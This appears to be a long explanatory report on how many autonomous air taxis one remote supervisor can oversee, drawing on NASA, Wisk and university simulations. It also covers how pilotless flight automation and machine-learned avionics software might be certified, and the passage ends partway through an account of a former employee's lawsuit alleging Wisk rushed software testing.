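In July 2026 Wisk announced that it had tested its planned ratio with NASA. Over four days, its supervisors oversaw simulated flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometers apart in the San Francisco Bay Area. They worked from Wisk's laboratory and talked to air traffic controllers in a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures, and the aircraft followed fixed instrument routes among conventional traffic.

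The test included emergencies. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations program, told Brinkmann, a journalist, that an aircraft might have to break off its approach and land somewhere else. A supervisor could also face more than one emergency at a time. According to Wisk (2026), the teams measured how quickly people responded to calls, how long tasks were delayed, and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured supervisors' workload with two standard questionnaires, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale.

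Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but no results for any of the four measures appear to be public. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated, so outsiders can't tell whether supervisors handled two simultaneous emergencies easily, barely or only some of the time. In a research overview that Ryan quotes, NASA says more cautiously that one pilot "could potentially" manage several aircraft in the future.

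The test was well designed because it combined live controllers, real routes and overlapping emergencies. If Wisk publishes the measurements, they could be the best evidence available on its ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft. Wisk has not said when it might repeat the test with real aircraft, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*.

### The supposed limit of four

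Researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five small drones at the same time, with each person monitoring only one, Aerospace America reports. They then simulated supervising several aircraft and asked operators for their opinions, including on static mock-ups of a display showing ten. The operators said that ten would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. In a paper presented in January 2026, the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display. Some people have read the paper as setting a limit of four aircraft.

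This doesn't mean a fifth aircraft is unsafe. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant in the audience, took the researchers to be saying that more than four would be problematic. By July, Brinkmann was calling it a NASA finding that more than four could overwhelm one person. Michael Politowicz, who co-wrote the paper, said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

Opinions about a mock-up are useful for designing a display, but they don't measure how well anyone supervises four or five aircraft. The operators also said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need automation to handle the routine work. Taken literally, that would rule out supervising even two aircraft without such automation.

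Politowicz and his NASA colleague Eric Chancey had already designed an experiment, called DRACO, that measures people's awareness directly. Participants watch recordings of two or four simulated air taxis for about ten minutes at a time. A memory task interrupts them often or rarely, for short or long periods. Three times in each run, the researchers stop and ask questions such as where each aircraft is, how high it is flying and which sector it will enter next.

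Chancey and Politowicz expected awareness to fall when interruptions were longer or more frequent, and when there were more aircraft. They planned for 30 participants, all with experience as pilots or drone operators. Eight had taken part by October 2024, when Chancey and Politowicz presented the design without results. The experiment alone can't establish how many aircraft one supervisor can oversee, because participants only watch and don't command any aircraft.

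In an earlier experiment that they cite, students watched one, two or three videos. Those who were interrupted understood the situation less well, but their knowledge of basic facts did not suffer significantly. A supervisor returning from a radio call might likewise know where all three aircraft are without realizing that two are heading for the same landing pad.

### Response times with one, three and five aircraft

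*Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly pilots acted. In a NASA simulation, each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, one with a single aircraft, one with three and one with five. The aircraft were modeled on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. The pilots had to circle over assigned areas, watch for events on a camera, talk to controllers and avoid other traffic. Each session included six conflicts with other traffic, four that occurred one at a time and two that occurred together.

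Pilots could select only one of their aircraft on the screen at a time, so a conflict could involve either the selected aircraft or another one. The table gives averages:

| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft selected | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft not selected | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Response when two conflicts coincide, aircraft selected | 14.2 s | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
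| Response when two conflicts coincide, aircraft not selected | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Reply to a text message | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |
| Extra time circling after a task should have ended | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |

The number of aircraft made almost no difference to response time when the pilot had already selected the right one. When two conflicts coincided, pilots took about twice as long to respond to the aircraft they had not selected. In those cases, the first alert came about 55 seconds before the aircraft would lose safe separation, so a 30-second response took up more than half of that time. Pilots were at fault in only three losses of separation in the experiment, one with three aircraft and two with five, and none was severe.

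The pilots kept the aircraft apart partly by letting less urgent work wait. With five aircraft, they left each one circling for an average of three and a half minutes too long. That delay is only inefficient for a Reaper, but an air taxi that waited that long for a decision would use more than a sixth of the 20-minute reserve that the FAA allows some powered-lift aircraft in good weather.

The pilots' workload score rose from 32 with one aircraft to 66 with three and 76 with five. One pilot called five aircraft "definitely the workload max" and recommended limiting shifts to two hours.

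These results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for air taxis. Rorie and colleagues excluded one pilot from the analysis for responding extremely slowly and losing separation unusually often. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but a regulator would want to know how often a qualified supervisor performs that badly. On the other hand, the simulated drones had no automatic collision avoidance. Wisk's aircraft are supposed to make urgent avoidance maneuvers by themselves, so the supervisor would not have to handle the most time-critical of these tasks.

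### Supervising 76 delivery drones

Much larger fleets seem manageable when each aircraft needs very little from the supervisor. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in a simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in flight for an hour, then an average of 76 for another hour. In each session, a crewed aircraft flew into the area, then two more arrived close together, and finally the weather worsened everywhere.

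Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University estimated pilots' workload from heart rate, eye movements, voice and other signals. Workload remained normal or low whether the pilots supervised 30 drones or 76. The pilots correctly answered about 93% of the questions testing their awareness with 30 drones and 96% with 76. The researchers write that the results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft makes pilots perform worse.

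This conclusion goes too far. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet second, after they had practised and learned what kinds of events to expect, and Adams and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to learning. The drones also took orders and delivered packages automatically. The pilots in the experiment could only pause the system so that no more drones would depart, and that decision is much the same for 76 drones as for 30.

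The change in the weather is more relevant to air taxis. Pilots were supposed to pause deliveries when a new weather report appeared on their screens. In the first session, four of the six had not paused them about two minutes after the report appeared, and three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. Most responded in time in the second session. The overall score was high despite these failures because the correct answer to many questions was that nothing was about to change.

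These were professional pilots with a manageable workload, so having too many aircraft probably doesn't explain why they overlooked the weather, the only event that affected the entire fleet. They watched nearby traffic closely, but the weather report was a line of text on a display that received about 3% of their glances.

Another Oregon State simulation suggests that four aircraft can be harder to supervise than 76. The university's *Drones for disaster response* describes a wildfire scenario in which a pilot supervised four large firefighting aircraft while taking spoken orders from a coordinator and listening to other pilots on the radio. The pilots managed overall, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once in distant places. The account gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

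According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Julie Adams, who led both evaluations, told a NASA-sponsored group that communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, drove the changes in performance and workload.

### How tasks fill a supervisor's time

Talking on the radio is demanding because a supervisor can't easily postpone it or do it for two aircraft at once. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, a NASA white paper (Lacher, 2025), identifies routine voice contact with controllers as a potential barrier to supervising several aircraft. One idea in the paper is to let a flight switch to a dedicated remote pilot when needed.

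Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor six times an hour, for one minute each time, for tasks such as approving a takeoff, answering a controller or checking a landing site. Each aircraft then takes up six minutes an hour, or 10% of the supervisor's time. Three aircraft take up 30%, and ten take up all of it.

Problems begin well before 100%, because tasks don't arrive in an orderly line. If they arrive at random and the supervisor deals with them in order, the average wait before a one-minute task begins is:

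wait = ρ ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes

Here ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The formula gives 13 seconds at 30% and more than a minute at 70%. Chancey and Politowicz cite research suggesting that performance drops significantly above 70%, which would limit this supervisor to seven aircraft.

Even seven may be too many. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions must include several kinds of waiting. An aircraft may wait while the person becomes familiar with its situation, while other aircraft are ahead of it in the queue, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. The last column below adds 20 seconds to each task for becoming familiar with the situation:

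| Aircraft | Time busy, one-minute tasks | Average wait | Time busy with 20 seconds added to each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13 seconds | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds | 67% |
| 7 | 70% | 70 seconds | 93% |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 120% |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | 133% |

Those 20 seconds reduce the limit from seven aircraft to five. If bad weather then doubled the number of tasks, three aircraft would keep the supervisor busy 80% of the time. On these assumptions, a supervisor could sensibly oversee three aircraft on ordinary days, but fewer in bad weather.

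The assumptions are invented, and different ones would give a different limit. The calculation also treats every task as belonging to one aircraft. Watching a map works differently, since one look can take in many aircraft. Adams and colleagues therefore modeled workload as growing with the logarithm of the number of drones:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

In this formula, a is the workload of monitoring one drone and n is the number of drones. Increasing the fleet from three drones to ten raises the workload by only about 39%, while the one-minute tasks more than triple. The model predicted overload with both fleets, but the pilots' measured workload never reached that level. A ratio based only on a model could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

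### Emergencies that affect every aircraft at once

Unrelated emergencies rarely coincide. Suppose each aircraft has an emergency that needs the supervisor's full attention once every 1,000 flight hours, and that it lasts ten minutes. The rate at which a second emergency begins during the first is:

N × (N − 1) × r² × d

N is the number of aircraft, r the rate of emergencies per hour and d the duration in hours. For three aircraft:

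3 × 2 × (1/1,000)² × (1/6) = 1 in 1 million hours of supervision

A supervisor overseeing ten aircraft would face such an overlap about once every 67,000 hours, 15 times as often as one overseeing three. A company with 100 supervisors on duty around the clock, each overseeing three aircraft, would have roughly one overlap a year.

This calculation fails when the emergencies have a common cause. A storm, a closed landing site or a network failure can affect all three aircraft in the same minute. If such an event happened once in 500 hours of supervision, it would be 2,000 times as common as two unrelated emergencies overlapping. An approval based only on the rate of unrelated emergencies would then leave out almost all the occasions when a supervisor has several problems at once.

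If a vertiport closes because a vehicle has broken down on its only pad, and each diversion takes the supervisor two minutes, the last of three aircraft waits four minutes for attention. The last of ten waits 18 minutes, nearly all of a 20-minute energy reserve. Automation can shorten this wait by proposing a new landing site for every aircraft and letting the supervisor approve all the diversions at once. However, it must not send them all to the same free pad, and aircraft under other supervisors may be heading there too. Under Boeing's plan for Wisk, the fleet manager is mainly responsible for preventing such conflicts. Controllers would still have to clear each aircraft, so radio calls could still cause delays.

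If the network fails, even having one supervisor for each aircraft would not restore the command links. The number of aircraft per supervisor matters mainly because the supervisor has to call controllers about each lost link.

Display design can help when one cause affects several aircraft. Participants in a 2018 workshop that Rorie and colleagues summarize asked how alerts should distinguish a problem with one aircraft from a problem with the whole fleet. During a storm, one warning with a list of affected aircraft would be easier to act on than ten separate alarms. Rorie and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance what the automation may do when the supervisor is busy. For example, if one aircraft already has an alert when a second comes into conflict with other traffic, the automation could steer the second one clear without the supervisor's approval.

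Operators could also give each supervisor aircraft in different parts of a region, so that a single storm would be less likely to affect them all. But this would make normal work harder, because the supervisor would have to follow the weather in more places, monitor more landing sites and probably deal with more controllers.

### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

A supervisor with too much to do could pass some aircraft to someone else. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, describe how NASA explored this in May 2022 with 13 experts: three commercial pilots, three remote pilots, a dispatcher and six air traffic controllers. They worked through 25 scenarios involving large remotely piloted aircraft. Only two scenarios were designed around handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

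The pilots mostly preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the healthy ones, because a normal flight takes less time to explain. They made an exception for busy airspace. A healthy aircraft on approach to a major airport may be harder to hand over than one with a minor fault cruising in quiet airspace.

According to Aptima, NASA Langley does the opposite with its small drones, handing over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. Either way, the troubled aircraft gets somebody's full attention. For a supervisor with three aircraft, keeping the troubled one means two easy handovers, while passing it on means one difficult handover. With ten aircraft, keeping it would mean nine handovers during an emergency, which makes the pilots' preference impractical for large fleets.

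Each handover risks losing information. Suppose a supervisor keeps an aircraft with an overheating motor and passes a healthy one to a colleague, but forgets to mention that a controller has just told it to slow down. The colleague sees the aircraft flying slower than planned and speeds it up, closing the gap to the aircraft ahead. Both supervisors might also think they are in charge of a flight, or each might think the other is. Wolter and Davikoff's experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass.

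The experts suggested several precautions:

- Software estimates each person's workload and recommends who should receive the aircraft.
- The receiver can review the flight before accepting it.
- The software fills in a checklist with the aircraft's position, clearances, faults and nearby traffic, and the person verifies it.
- Supervisors who work in the same area sit together, so they already know the local weather and traffic.

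The experts discussed these ideas but did not test them. In February 2026, NASA's working group on supervising several aircraft was still developing best practices for handovers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026).

Handovers also work least well when all the supervisors need them at once. A storm over the city could overload every supervisor in the room, particularly if they sit in groups by area. Suppose ten supervisors are overseeing 30 aircraft and the weather prevents any of them from handling more than two. The company would need five more supervisors immediately. Wolter and Davikoff's experts considered keeping people on standby but gave the idea little support, because it would defeat the purpose of having fewer people than aircraft. A cheaper solution is to have fewer aircraft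 in the air before the storm arrives, which requires a good forecast and a company willing to cancel flights.

### Measurements needed to approve a ratio

Regulators do not yet have an established way to approve a ratio. Aptima (2026), which runs the NASA group's meetings, reports that one team is developing simulations that operators could run thousands of times before applying to the FAA, to estimate how often people need to intervene and how often an operation becomes unsafe. Samantha Emerson, who leads the project for Aptima, says the right ratio also depends on traffic density, the size of the area and the person's role.

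Thousands of computer runs are useful for finding rare combinations of events, but their results depend on the assumed human behavior. An applicant would first need to measure:

- how many tasks each flight creates, how long they take and how much both increase in bad weather
- the slowest responses as well as the average, including those of supervisors who perform poorly
- how many radio calls supervisors miss, misunderstand or answer for the wrong aircraft
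- how long they take to notice an event that affects the whole fleet
- how well they handle a storm, a closed landing site and a network failure with every aircraft in flight
- how often handovers lose information, including when colleagues are also busy

Each supervisor should do the tests with one, two, three and more aircraft, in random order so that practice doesn't favor the larger numbers. As in tests of pilot takeovers, some emergencies should come after hours of uneventful work.

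The tests would also have to include many emergencies. If supervisors handled 100 simulated emergencies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Four days of simulation are therefore enough to find serious problems with a given ratio of aircraft to supervisors, but probably not enough to show that failures are rare.

A regulator could set the number of aircraft each supervisor may oversee according to conditions, for example three in good weather, two when storms are likely, and only one if that aircraft is in trouble. Before each takeoff, the company would have to show that it has enough supervisors on duty to meet the lower limits if conditions worsened.

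## Whether automation can be shown safe without a pilot as backup

Limiting the number of aircraft per supervisor helps only while the supervisor can communicate with them. Wisk's aircraft must also be able to finish a flight safely without help from the ground, and the company has to prove this to the FAA before it carries passengers. Engineers have good methods for finding and controlling the failures they can foresee, but much weaker ones for failures nobody has thought of, which regulators have so far relied on the pilot to handle.

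### The pilot's place in the hazard assessment

Certification relies on a functional hazard assessment. Analysts take each function of the aircraft, such as controlling thrust, and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. Neogi and colleagues explain that, under the standard method, the analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure and how the failure would affect the crew, the other occupants and the aircraft. A separate human factors team does the analysis behind these descriptions. The severity of the failure then determines how rare it must be.

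Expecting a pilot to respond to a failure can loosen the limit on how often that failure may happen. In a large airliner, a "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Suppose analysts class a failure as major because they expect a pilot to correct it. If it would be catastrophic without a pilot, designers of a pilotless aircraft have to make it 10,000 times rarer. Analysts can also be wrong about how pilots on board will respond, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

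Other US rules are also written for aircraft with a pilot. Designers must provide alerts so that the crew can correct dangerous failures. Designers of large airplanes must also provide equipment that behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene.

### A motor failure with no pilot to respond

Suppose an aircraft with eight motors is hovering 50 meters above a landing pad. One motor stops, and the software that should detect the failure and rebalance the others fails too. With a pilot on board, the hazard assessment might list five responses. Without one, each needs a replacement:

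| Expected response from a pilot | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Notice that the aircraft is tilting | A second fault detector with its own sensors and power supply |
| Switch off the failed motor | A controller on each motor that cuts the power if the motor's speed is wrong |
| Steady the aircraft | A simple backup control program that can keep the aircraft level without knowing which motor failed |
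| Decide whether to land on the pad below | A list of reachable landing sites that the computers update throughout the flight |
| Warn controllers and passengers | An automatic emergency signal and a recorded announcement |

These replacements add weight and can fail in new ways. A controller that can switch off a failed motor could also switch off a healthy one by mistake. If each controller did this once in 10,000 hours, an aircraft with eight of them would lose a healthy motor about every 1,250 hours. The aircraft should survive losing one motor, but if all eight controllers run the same software, a single error could stop every motor at once, which is a new catastrophic failure for the hazard assessment. Designers could allow only one controller at a time to cut the power, but then the controllers would have to communicate, and that connection could fail as well.

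A backup computer could replace the pilot in Aerofugia's fault tree only if it still worked in the conditions that had disabled the main system, such as overheating, water in the electronics or misleading sensor data.

Some failures in the safety assessment require the same protection with or without a pilot. For example, a pilot may be unable to help if the system that controls all the rotors fails. The extra work for a pilotless aircraft comes from failures that analysts would otherwise count on a pilot to handle. Developers could make the debate more concrete by publishing how many such failures there are.

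### Why test flights cannot supply the proof

Flying for a long time without a catastrophic failure is evidence of safety, but the number of hours required is enormous. If such failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company must fly long enough that an aircraft failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

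e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷), T is about 30 million hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying five hours every day, would fly 912,500 hours a year and take about 33 years to reach that total.

| Rate to be shown, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 500 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 33 years |
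| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 330 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 3,300 years |

A single failure would raise the number of hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from 30 million to about 47 million, or 52 years. A major software change would also make some of the earlier hours irrelevant.

Today's records are tiny by comparison. Even if Joby's Caravans had flown their 800 automated hours without a serious failure, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 270 hours. EHang's nearly 100,000 safe flights would put its rate below about one in 33,000 flights, but only if the aircraft and conditions were much the same on every flight, and EHang's total covers a series of aircraft.

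Flight hours are more useful for measuring the overall accident rate. After about 20 months without a fatal accident, a fleet of 500 air taxis could show that its rate was below two fatal accidents per million hours, the lower of ANAC's figures for comparable small aircraft. But many of those hours would be flown with passengers on board, and a fleet whose true rate was exactly two per million would have a 95% chance of a fatal accident during that time. Regulators therefore need most of the evidence before service begins.

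### Redundancy and software assurance

Redundancy means having spare equipment that can take over. Two computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours if their failures were unrelated. If 1% of failures had a cause that stopped both computers, they would fail together about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. Designers can reduce this risk by using separate power supplies and sensors, and software from different teams, but they can't eliminate it, because two teams may misunderstand a requirement in the same way.

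Regulators evaluate software by checking how the developer wrote and tested it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the usual process. Engineers document what the software must do, connect its behavior to those requirements and test that it meets each one. They also test it with failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data. Assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

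This process is good at finding mistakes in code, but it can't guarantee that the requirements are right. For example, if the requirements don't cover blocked landing pads, an aircraft that has lost its command link might continue to one even though its software meets every requirement.

### Simulation, hazard analysis and formal proof

A thousand computers simulating flights around the clock at ten times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in about four months. These hours can't replace real ones in the calculation above, because the simulated aircraft encounters only the faults, weather and traffic that programmers have included. Simulation is more useful for finding dangerous combinations of known problems, such as a gust during a motor failure.

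Hazard analysis can identify some of the situations that simulations should include. Researchers at MIT used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by unsafe commands as well as by broken parts. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the operation, then ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to not give it, or to give it at the wrong time.

The MIT team's extension, STPA-Teaming, is a method for finding commands that are dangerous in combination. Suppose a supervisor diverts an air taxi to a free pad just as its automation begins an emergency landing at another. Either action might be safe alone, but if the aircraft carries out part of each plan, it could run out of battery power between the two pads. Analysts look for gaps and overlaps in authority between the supervisor and the automation, and for problems when control passes from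 one to the other.

The team identified nine features of shared control that can create such hazards, including shared authority and changes in who belongs to the team. Neogi and colleagues then examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems and reported that designers were using all nine features, and that systems not yet in service tended to have more of them. The sample came mostly from research on teamwork between people and machines, so it may not be typical of aerospace.

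STPA-Teaming can reveal a hazard that a list of possible part failures would miss, but it doesn't estimate how often the hazard will occur. It also depends partly on analysts' rules of thumb. Researchers applied it to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones, and said a general template for drawing the control relationships would make new hazards easier to find.

Engineers increasingly check safety with computer models of the design, but if a model leaves out a dangerous situation, a favorable result can't be trusted. A team at Iowa State University developed a method that looks for three causes of such omissions: wrong safety limits, wrong assumptions about how the system behaves, and badly designed controllers. The method makes omissions less likely but can't show that none remain.

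Formal proof goes further than testing because it covers every case that a mathematical model allows. The Collins Aerospace team used it on an automated copilot. They specified what each component had to do and what conditions it needed from the rest of the system. They proved that if every component met its specification, the whole system would meet its requirements. They also translated the copilot's decision software into a form that another program could check against selected safety requirements.

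The team applied the method to a system that learned when to warn the pilot about an unreliable sensor, and proved that the system met all its requirements. The process also exposed conflicting assumptions while the designers were still deciding what the pilot and the automation should do.

The learning was less certain. In 50 training trials, the warning preferences settled after about 35, but different starting values could have produced different final thresholds. Neogi and colleagues call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science". A proof can show that the software will warn the pilot whenever an error exceeds its threshold, but not that the threshold is sensible. The proof also holds only while the real sensors, computers and people behave as they do in the model.

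Several methods used together are much stronger than any one alone, since analysis can suggest situations to simulate and proof can cover logic that would take too long to test exhaustively. But all of them can miss the same hazard if nobody thinks of it. Neogi and colleagues conclude that no design process will ever find every hazard in a complex operation.

### The FAA's four categories of automation

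The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) avoids calling a whole aircraft autonomous. It asks developers to specify which tasks they are automating, and sorts each task into one of four categories. The examples below apply them to air taxis:

| Category | Who can perform the task | Must the pilot monitor it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The pilot, with help from automation | Yes | A display suggests when to slow down |
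| Supervised | Automation or the pilot | Yes | Automation flies the approach while the pilot watches |
| Alternative | Automation in some conditions, the pilot in all | Not while it is operating | Automation holds the course in suitable weather |
| Autonomous | Only automation | No | Computers divide the work among the rotors |

In this scheme, a task is autonomous only if the pilot has no means of performing it. By that definition, even a piloted air taxi controls its individual rotors autonomously, because nobody on board can do so. Joby and Archer, like Wisk, therefore have to show that some automation is safe without a pilot as backup. Wisk has to show this for more tasks, including some that require judgment about the outside world.

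The FAA expects autonomous automation to respond appropriately in "all possible operational conditions", since nobody can take over. A Wisk supervisor can normally choose another landing site, so that task seems to belong in the alternative category, but if the command link drops, the automation must choose the site alone. Wisk should therefore design the automation for this task to the stricter standard from the start.

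In its framework, the FAA also recommends matching the amount of proof to the risk and working within existing rules where possible. The manufacturer's safety case has to cover equipment off the aircraft, such as the ground station, and companies should monitor flights for conditions their designers did not foresee. These principles are sensible, but the FAA presents them as a first step and does not say how much testing would be enough. It acknowledges that traditional failure assessments don't account for the range of pilots' behavior, and that autonomous tasks can make unforeseen conditions difficult or impossible for a pilot to manage.

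### Fixed rules and learned software

Software can follow rules that programmers write, or it can learn from examples. To check whether a landing pad is clear, fixed-rule software might reject any pad where a laser scan finds an object more than 20 centimeters high. Learned software might use a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, that engineers have trained on thousands of pictures of clear and blocked pads.

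In *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), who worked on drone simulation at Microsoft, argue that real surroundings vary too much for programmers to write a rule for every case. They are enthusiastic about learned methods but note the concern that neural networks can only fill in between the examples they have seen, so the training data must include unusual cases. A network trained without pictures of snow might mistake a snow-covered obstacle for an empty landing pad.

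The usual software checks work poorly on neural networks. Engineers can't trace an individual number in the network to a written requirement. They also normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise an entire network. A perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next picture. The FAA likewise states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance can't rely on traditional methods.

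Testing on more pictures helps, but it has the same statistical limit as test flights. A network must recognize about 30,000 independent pictures of blocked pads without a miss before testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Thousands of frames from one video are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene.

Air taxi developers disclose little about which tasks they give to machine-learned software. Wisk says its decision-making software is deterministic, which suggests fixed rules. But a trained network that no longer changes also gives the same output for the same input, so Wisk's software could still include one. The statement also covers only decision-making, while learned software is most attractive for recognizing objects, which pilots do by eye.

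The clearest example from certification is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace used to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a calculation that required much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the FAA treated the function as level D, the level for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm. Part of this account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins.

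### Approval of learned software in Europe and the United States

European regulators have tried to write general guidance first. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) described four levels of AI, from 0 for systems that only process information to 3 for advanced automation with little or no human intervention. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to show that the training data represent the planned operating conditions, test the neural network on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on inputs it has not seen.

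EASA is only beginning to deal with aircraft that have no pilot on board. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers advanced automation for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on August 12. EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

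A shared technical standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on it since forming a joint committee in 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that had received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and was due for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as still a draft, with a target date of December 31.

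The bigger problem for air taxis is the standard's scope. It covers only networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it goes no higher than assurance level C. As of 2025, EASA also planned to exclude learned software from levels A and B initially. If missing an obstacle could be catastrophic, obstacle-detection software would need level A in Europe, or level B under the FAA's 2024 draft policy. Learned software for that task would therefore need evidence beyond what the standard covers. Putting the network inside a larger conventional system would not automatically lower the level required.

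The FAA is considering uses of learned software case by case instead of writing general rules first. A company proposes a use, and it and the FAA write an issue paper recording how the software will meet existing requirements. The FAA intends to start with less critical uses and with networks that don't change after approval. The case-by-case approach lets a company propose a critical function without waiting for a general standard, but an agreement on software that advises on cruising altitude sets little precedent for software that has to land an aircraft.

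Some speakers in industry discussions have questioned whether learned software needs special treatment. One of them, Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, wants regulators to verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, however it was built. That is reasonable for an advisory tool, which engineers can test thoroughly enough for the risk. Where a failure would be catastrophic, regulators can't observe the software's behavior for the 30 million hours needed, so they look at how developers built it.

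FAA-sponsored researchers are looking for an alternative. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical airplane that uses neural networks and three cameras to align itself with the runway's center after touchdown. They assigned the system to level A to make the exercise demanding, and considered one version that a person could override and one with no human involvement.

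Paul and colleagues organized their safety argument around three properties: the specified behavior must be what users need, the system must behave that way in foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does must be harmless. The third is especially difficult to show for a neural network because engineers can't list everything it has learned. They consider the results promising but say the approach needs more work to be robust and practical. Their report is not FAA policy, and steering along a runway is simpler than descending to a rooftop between buildings.

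A bipartisan bill in Congress may speed up the FAA's certification process. It would require the agency to publish a plan for improving issue papers and expected times for certification steps, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. A Senate committee approved an amended version in July 2026. Clearer deadlines could help manufacturers plan, but they would still lack evidence that automation is safe without a pilot as backup.

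### Test flights and accidents

The American integration program has so far produced little evidence about flying without a pilot. Aviation International News reports that the program's first uncrewed flights took place in late August 2026, when the helicopter company Bristow operated Elroy Air's cargo aircraft in Louisiana. Joby and Reliable Robotics kept safety pilots on board.

Test-flight accidents have revealed problems with the aircraft themselves. In February 2022, a remotely piloted Joby prototype crashed in California during a high-speed test. The NTSB found that a propeller blade had come off. In August 2023, a remotely piloted prototype from the British company Vertical Aerospace crashed during a test of how it would fly after a motor failure. British investigators found that it had also lost a propeller blade. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

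Neither accident shows whether a pilot on board would have done better, but both matter for the calculations above because a loose blade can hit another rotor or cut wiring. Designers who treat motor failures as unrelated would underestimate how often an aircraft loses several motors at once.

Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new divisions of work between people and machines in stages, beginning with public services such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risks would also benefit substantially. Uncrewed cargo flights fit this approach well because a crash is less likely to kill anyone. But they can't supply all the evidence needed for air taxis unless the aircraft also fly in city winds and near buildings, and land on small pads. Operators would also need to record near misses and surprising behavior, since waiting for crashes would take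 too long.

### The lawsuit over software testing at Wisk

Test flights can't reveal every software error, so regulators depend on developers to test thoroughly and keep honest records. In a lawsuit filed in California in 2026, Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager, alleges that Wisk put its schedule ahead of thorough testing. She is suing Wisk and Boeing for discrimination, retaliation and wrongful termination.

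The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims* gives the fullest account. O'Neill's team had to connect Wisk's ground-control software to the system that controls the aircraft's flight and navigation. She says that in the fall of 2024 they found the onboard code so disorganized that she doubted they could complete the tests the FAA required. She asked for more time, but according to the lawsuit, Wisk's leaders repeatedly said they could not delay the aircraft's first flight.

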